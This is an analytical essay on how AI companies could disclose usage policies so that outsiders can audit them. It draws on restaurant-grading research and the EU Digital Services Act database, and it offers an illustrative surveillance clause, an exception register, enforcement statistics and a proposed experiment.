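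A more modest law could let companies choose their own safeguards but require each framework to state a measurable threshold, a deadline and the person responsible for the decision. Ball's argument is much weaker against such a law, because a company could change its safeguards as the technology changed. A company might still set an easy threshold, but critics could point that out.

Any such law may be hard to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most ambitious state AI bills had failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. If legislators mostly copy what companies already do, vague company promises could lead to weak laws.

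## Which forms of disclosure would let the public audit a usage policy?

Even if a law required measurable promises, companies could still publish them in a form that hardly anyone can check. Research on other compulsory disclosures gives some idea of what works. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) found that laws requiring companies to publish particular facts, such as the calories in a restaurant meal, succeed only if people see the information, understand it and use it when they choose what to buy. Companies must then notice their customers' choices and respond by improving. Disclosure is much more likely to work when the facts fit a decision people already make.

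### What restaurant grades changed

In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors had scored kitchens for years, but restaurants didn't have to show diners the results. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Revenue had not followed hygiene scores before the grades, but afterward restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. They also estimated that the grades cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

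Officials in many other places cited the fall in admissions when they debated their own grades. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the evidence does not show that the grades caused it. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before grading began, and illness then fell across the region. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same "effect" there.

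Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result in a reply with the same title and suggested that the grades might also have affected neighbouring counties. The critics answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that the effect disappeared once they added two more years of earlier data. They also pointed out that such spillovers would undermine the original comparison.

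The hospital figures mattered because Jin and Leslie had used them to rule out more lenient inspection as the reason scores rose. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue. The evidence that grades influenced diners is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made kitchens cleaner.

Diners see a restaurant's grade while choosing where to eat, but very few people choose a chatbot by comparing rules on surveillance, so a letter grade in an app store would probably change little. The people whose decisions already depend on a usage policy are corporate buyers comparing suppliers, journalists deciding whether an accusation is sound, and employees wondering whether to object to a contract. They need exact wording and evidence more than a simple grade, and they can explain both to everyone else.

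### Seven formats compared

The table matches seven forms of disclosure to the steps of scrutiny they help with most. The costs are rough judgements, since hardly anyone has measured them.

| Format | Step it mainly helps | Evidence so far | Cost to the company | How the company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered clauses with definitions and borderline cases | Understanding | Indirect, from studies of readers who disagree | Drafting time and lost flexibility | Include only easy cases |
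| Short summary linked to the binding text | Noticing | Good on speed, poor on accuracy when companies write it | Low | Summarise only the flattering rules |
| Permanent dated versions, a redline and a list of material changes | Comparing | One closely traced revision | Low | Rewrite everything at once, or call a weakening a clarification |
| Public register of exceptions and government terms | Making facts available | No direct test | High if customers object | Call an exception an "interpretation" |
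| Enforcement tables | Making facts available | Mixed, from online platforms | High | Choose convenient definitions |
| Machine-readable text | Noticing and comparing | Mixed | Low | Fill the required fields with empty phrases |
| Channel for challenges, with a deadline | Getting a response | Indirect, from pollution complaints in China | Rises with the number of complaints | Send form replies |

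### Rules that people can cite

European law already requires some of this from online platforms. Under Article 14 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, the terms under which they restrict content must be in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language" and in a machine-readable format, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Platforms must also tell users about significant changes to those terms.

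When a platform removes a post, the DSA requires it to give an explanation that is "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that this phrase has no benchmark, so platforms largely decide for themselves how much detail to give.

Borderline cases are a more practical test of a policy's clarity than adjectives. If a company has to say whether its surveillance rule covers an employer reading staff messages, it can't leave the rule completely open to interpretation. OpenAI does something similar in its Model Spec by showing good and bad answers to difficult requests. Companies will prefer to publish easy cases, so outsiders should be able to submit some of them.

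A summary can save readers time, but the studies of privacy labels found that many did not match the full policy. It would help if each line of the summary linked to a numbered clause in the policy. The company should also agree that if the summary and the policy conflict, the version that promises more applies, which would give it a reason to write the summary carefully.

### Old versions and machine-readable text

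Companies clearly identify only about a third of the material changes to their safety frameworks, so usage policies probably need better change records too. Zhu proposes that companies list each material change and its direction in a form that readers can check against the text. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for a changelog of how and why a framework changed, but a company can satisfy that with a vague line.

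A list of changes points readers to the edits that matter, and a redline lets them check whether the company left any out. Publishing both takes little work, because software produces the redline and the company's lawyers presumably know what they meant to change.

OpenAI has shown that permanent versions are feasible by keeping dated editions of the Model Spec online and publishing the source text on GitHub, where anyone can compare versions. The European Commission keeps its own archive of large online platforms' past terms, from which Ranucci and colleagues retrieved 480 documents covering 31 services.

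In a machine-readable policy, each clause would have a permanent identifier, a date and links to the definitions it uses. Software could then follow a clause that moved to another document, where human readers easily lose track of it. Software would be less reliable at interpreting the clause. Ranucci and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to match passages from platforms' terms to official categories such as fraud or violence. On a sample of 75 passages, a human reader agreed with only about 30% of the specific categories it assigned. Newer models would probably do better, and because only one person checked the sample, some of the disagreements may have been that person's mistakes.

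Records can also pass automatic checks while being empty or false. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, tested a format for recording decisions by making 164 variants of three sample records, with one deliberate defect in each variant. The software rejected every variant with a required field missing, but it accepted a record in which the fields for the claim, the rule, the limits and the route for challenges were present but blank. A false record could pass every check that Brandes devised, because the software had nothing outside the record to compare it with.

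### Lessons from Europe's moderation database

The DSA has also produced the largest experiment so far in publishing how companies enforce their own rules. Platforms must explain each decision to restrict content and send a copy of the explanation to a database that anyone can search, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes. Earlier reports gave only totals covering six months or more, according to *Automated Transparency* (2024).

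*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) examined all 353 million records that eight social networks submitted in the database's first 100 days. The platforms left most optional fields blank. None of them recorded the content's language, although most could probably detect it automatically. X marked every decision as made without automation, but said in its own report that it sometimes removed content automatically.

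Some of the vagueness came from the form. Platforms must choose one of 17 categories for each decision, and one option is "other violation" of their terms. Ranucci and colleagues observe that every banned act also violates the terms, so this option always applies. An AI company could avoid the problem by reporting enforcement under the numbered clauses of its own usage policy, with no catch-all category.

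The Commission introduced standard templates for the platforms' summary reports in July 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first of these reports with the database, looking at actions that platforms had taken on their own initiative under their terms. Facebook's two totals were within about 7% of each other. YouTube reported about 30 million such actions, excluding those on adverts, but the database contained only about 170,000. The comparison could not show which of YouTube's figures was right.

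Some denominators were also wrong. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. It also reported that its automated moderation of users' content had a recall (the share of violations caught) of 0.0015, which would mean it missed 99.85% of violations. YouTube more likely calculated something unusual, but readers can't tell.

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) proposed that AI companies publish regular reports following six principles, so that they would not repeat social media's mistakes. The best social media reports already followed three of these principles by putting everything in one place, in a fixed structure, with enough context to interpret it. They generally lacked the other three: someone other than the company deciding what to include, a standard format, and an explanation of how the company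 calculated each figure.

Of these, outside control over the contents probably matters most, because otherwise a company can leave out whatever embarrasses it. The DSA made X break down its moderators by language, which revealed that more than 2,000 worked mainly in English and at most two in Polish. Voluntary reports are also easy to abandon. Bommasani and colleagues found that major platforms' new voluntary reporting had declined steeply since 2021.

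YouTube's figures show that even mandatory templates need someone to check them. An enforcement table should therefore come with definitions of its terms and a sample of cases reviewed by an outside auditor.

### Exceptions and complaints

A register of exceptions would address the obstacle that outsiders found hardest to overcome, private contracts. Anthropic took a small step towards one in June 2024, when it announced that it had written exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies, covering work such as foreign intelligence analysis. It did not name the agencies. A full register would list every exception, what it allows and when it ends.

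Brandes argues that such entries must answer ten questions before a reader can explain a decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. The questions make a useful checklist, and the European database's format fully covers only four of them. It has no field for why the decision needed judgement, what it depends on, whether anyone could repeat it or how to contest it. Of 25 real records from 25 platforms, only two addressed any of these points in their free text. A language model coded the records and Brandes checked the coding, so that count is less certain than the finding that the fields are missing.

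The last of the seven formats gives outsiders a right to an answer. Anyone could file a challenge that cited a clause and some evidence, and the company would have 30 days to reply on the merits. Publishing the challenges and noting which replies are overdue would add pressure, as public complaints did in the Chinese pollution experiment. The company would need to group duplicates, because AI makes it easy to send thousands of complaints, but it should not be able to reject a challenge just because it came from a campaign group.

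### An illustration: rewriting a surveillance clause

In April 2024, Google's policy for its generative AI banned "tracking or monitoring people without their consent". This ban is hard to apply because it doesn't specify whether one search counts as monitoring, whether it covers records bought from a data broker, or whether accepting an app's terms counts as consent.

The drafts below are only illustrations. The rewritten clause is not Google's, and the customer, dates and figures are all invented.

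> **4.2 Surveillance of individuals.** (a) Customers may not use our models to create, update or search a record of an identifiable person's movements, contacts, or political or religious activity, unless that person has agreed to this particular use. (b) The ban covers information that is public, bought or already in the customer's possession. It also covers people the customer was not targeting but could have expected the results to include. (c) A person is identifiable if the customer could name them by combining the information with other data it holds or can buy. Accepting a website's general terms does not count as agreeing. (d) The ban does not cover what elected officials say or do in their public role. Any other exception takes effect only when it appears in our public register.

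| Borderline case | Ruling |
|---|---|
| A newspaper compiles a minister's speeches and votes | Allowed under (d) |
| A city counts the people crossing a square, using data that can't identify them | Allowed, because nobody is identifiable |
| An employer uses door records to work out who went to a union meeting | Banned under (a) |
| An agency searches bought phone data for foreign agents, knowing that the results will include ordinary citizens | Banned under (a) and (b) unless the register lists an exception |

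Someone who saw a leaked request for a list of people at a protest could now identify which part of the clause the request broke. Part (b) also covers bought data and foreseeable incidental results, both of which were problems in OpenAI's Pentagon contract.

The draft still has faults because, read literally, it bans asking an assistant to check a friend's travel plans. Someone drafting a precise rule can easily miss a harmless case like this, and a reader could use the challenge channel to get it fixed.

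The change record has to admit that the new clause is narrower in some ways.

| Change from the old wording | Direction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly covers public and bought data | Stronger | Customers disagreed about whether the ban applied |
| Explicitly covers people who were not the target | Stronger | Large searches affect many bystanders |
| Covers only movements, contacts, and political or religious activity | Weaker | The old wording could have covered a shop's sales records |
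| Exempts elected officials' public conduct | Weaker | Journalists need to report on it |

A company that was proud of its new clause might be tempted to announce only the first two changes.

The exception entry includes the four items that Brandes found missing from the European format.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and clause | E-14, exception to 4.2(a) |
| Customer | A national police agency |
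| What it may do | Search public posts for sightings of children reported missing |
| Limits | No files on anyone else; deletes the results after 30 days |
| Why this needed judgement | The results may show the movements of adults seen with a child |
| What it depends on | A court order for each child |
| Who approved it | Chief compliance officer, March 1, 2027 |
| Start and end | April 1, 2027 to March 31, 2028 |
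| Who can repeat the decision | The outside auditor, using the full contract and the court orders |
| What is withheld, and why | The agency's name, because it could reveal an active investigation; the auditor will review this by October 1, 2027 |
| How to challenge it | Public form, with a reply within 30 days |

The enforcement row covers clause 4.2 for consumer accounts from January to June 2027. Business and government customers would have rows of their own.

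| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Active accounts | 20,000,000 |
| Accounts that software flagged and staff reviewed | 9,000 |
| Confirmed breaches | 1,500 |
| Warnings and closures | 900 and 600 |
| Appeals against closure, and reversals | 60 and 12 |
| Mistakes in an independent review of 200 random closures | 10 |
| Breaches in a random sample of 5,000 unflagged accounts | 2 |

The two random samples make the row much more informative than a count of bans. If 5% of the closures in the sample were mistakes, about 30 of the 600 probably were, so appeals corrected fewer than half of them. The other sample gives a rough estimate of the breaches that the company missed:

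$$\frac{2}{5{,}000} \times 19{,}991{,}000 \approx 8{,}000.$$

The company's detection rate would then be about

$$\frac{1{,}500}{1{,}500 + 8{,}000} \approx 16\%.$$

With only two breaches in the sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 61%. If the company had checked 50,000 accounts and found 20 breaches, the interval would narrow to between 11% and 24%. But its staff would have had to look through the private conversations of ten times as many people, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong. For very rare abuses, it may be better to sample more heavily from high-risk customers and publish the sampling rates.

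### Seeing is not controlling

According to Zhu's summary, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in 2018 that the ideal of transparency confuses seeing with knowing. Even people who see and understand what is disclosed may be unable to change anything. A perfect register could show that a company had exempted every police force in the country, but the exemptions would remain in force.

This is a good objection to relying on disclosure alone, but disclosure can sometimes change conduct before anyone complains. Weil and colleagues cite research on chemical companies that reduced toxic pollution before the public and press had responded to the companies' newly published figures.

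Companies can also attach consequences to a failure to disclose. Under part (d) of the illustrative clause, an exception takes effect only when it appears in the register. A customer with an unlisted exception would be breaking the policy, so the customer's lawyers would have a reason to insist on an entry. If an auditor had to report missed reply deadlines to the state attorney general, a company would also take some risk by ignoring a challenge. Neither arrangement would help much with a classified system, where outsiders can't see whether the customer keeps to the published terms.

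### Abusers and confidential customers

A company can publish its rules while keeping secret how it detects violations. Revealing detection methods can help people break the rules. If a company disclosed that it investigates any request involving more than 50 names, an abuser would send 49 at a time. Publishing a rule that the police may not compile lists of protesters doesn't carry this risk, because knowing the rule doesn't help them compile a list.

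Some borderline cases are dangerous to publish, especially those involving biological weapons, where an example might reveal which step of a process matters. The company could show these cases only to an auditor and publish how many it had withheld. Enforcement tables carry a different risk, because abusers would target clauses with low detection rates. Publishing the figures six months late would reduce that risk by giving the company time to improve its checks, and the public would still learn about the failure.

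Customers also have legitimate secrets. A drug company may not want competitors to learn that it uses AI to study toxins, and police may need to hide an investigation. What the AI company has allowed usually matters more to the public than the customer's name. The European database similarly describes moderation decisions without including the moderated content or personal data.

Leaving out the name won't always be enough, because some descriptions fit only one customer. In those cases the company could combine several exceptions into one entry. Companies already combine government requests for users' data, as Google did in 2010 when it first reported them as totals by country. US law also lets companies report national security orders in wide bands, such as 0 to 499. A band is a poor substitute for contract terms, but it would at least show the public that exceptions exist and whether they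 are becoming more common.

### A trial with planted changes

Nobody seems to have tested which of these formats helps people notice that a usage policy has been weakened, but a fairly cheap experiment could. Researchers would write two versions of an invented policy, each about 3,000 words long, with 12 differences between them. Four would weaken a rule, four would strengthen one and four would only change the wording. Researchers would mainly test whether readers found one particular weakening, such as the deletion of "bought" from clause 4.2(b).

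The researchers would randomly assign readers to five groups. Everyone would get both versions, and some would get extra help:

1. Nothing more.
2. A short announcement of the kind that companies publish.
3. A redline.
4. A redline and a complete list of material changes, with their direction.
5. A redline and the same list, but without the weakening that serves as the main test.

The experiment would compare the second, third and fourth groups with the first. It would also compare the fifth with the third, to see whether an incomplete list is worse than none. Readers who trust the list may stop checking the redline, and a company could then hide a change by listing all the others.

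Suppose that 40% of readers find the main weakening without help, and that a format is worth adopting if it raises this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, after correcting for four comparisons, each group would need about

$$n = \frac{(2.50 + 0.84)^2\,(0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.6 - 0.4)^2} \approx 134$$

readers, or 670 in total. They should include journalists, campaigners and law students, who are more likely than most people to do this work in real life. The researchers should pay them for each correct finding and deduct something for each false alarm, or the best strategy would be to report every edit.

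The results should also cover teams, because only one person has to notice a problem. If each reader independently has a 40% chance of finding a change, a team of five has a 92% chance of catching it. Raising the individual rate to 60% would increase the team's chance only to 99%. But some changes may be hard for everyone to spot, in which case adding readers would help much less than improving the format. The researchers could test this by pooling the answers of randomly chosen readers within each group.

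People in an experiment know they are looking for something, but real readers usually don't. To see how much this matters, the researchers could give an extra group two versions of the policy with no material changes and count how many weakenings they report.
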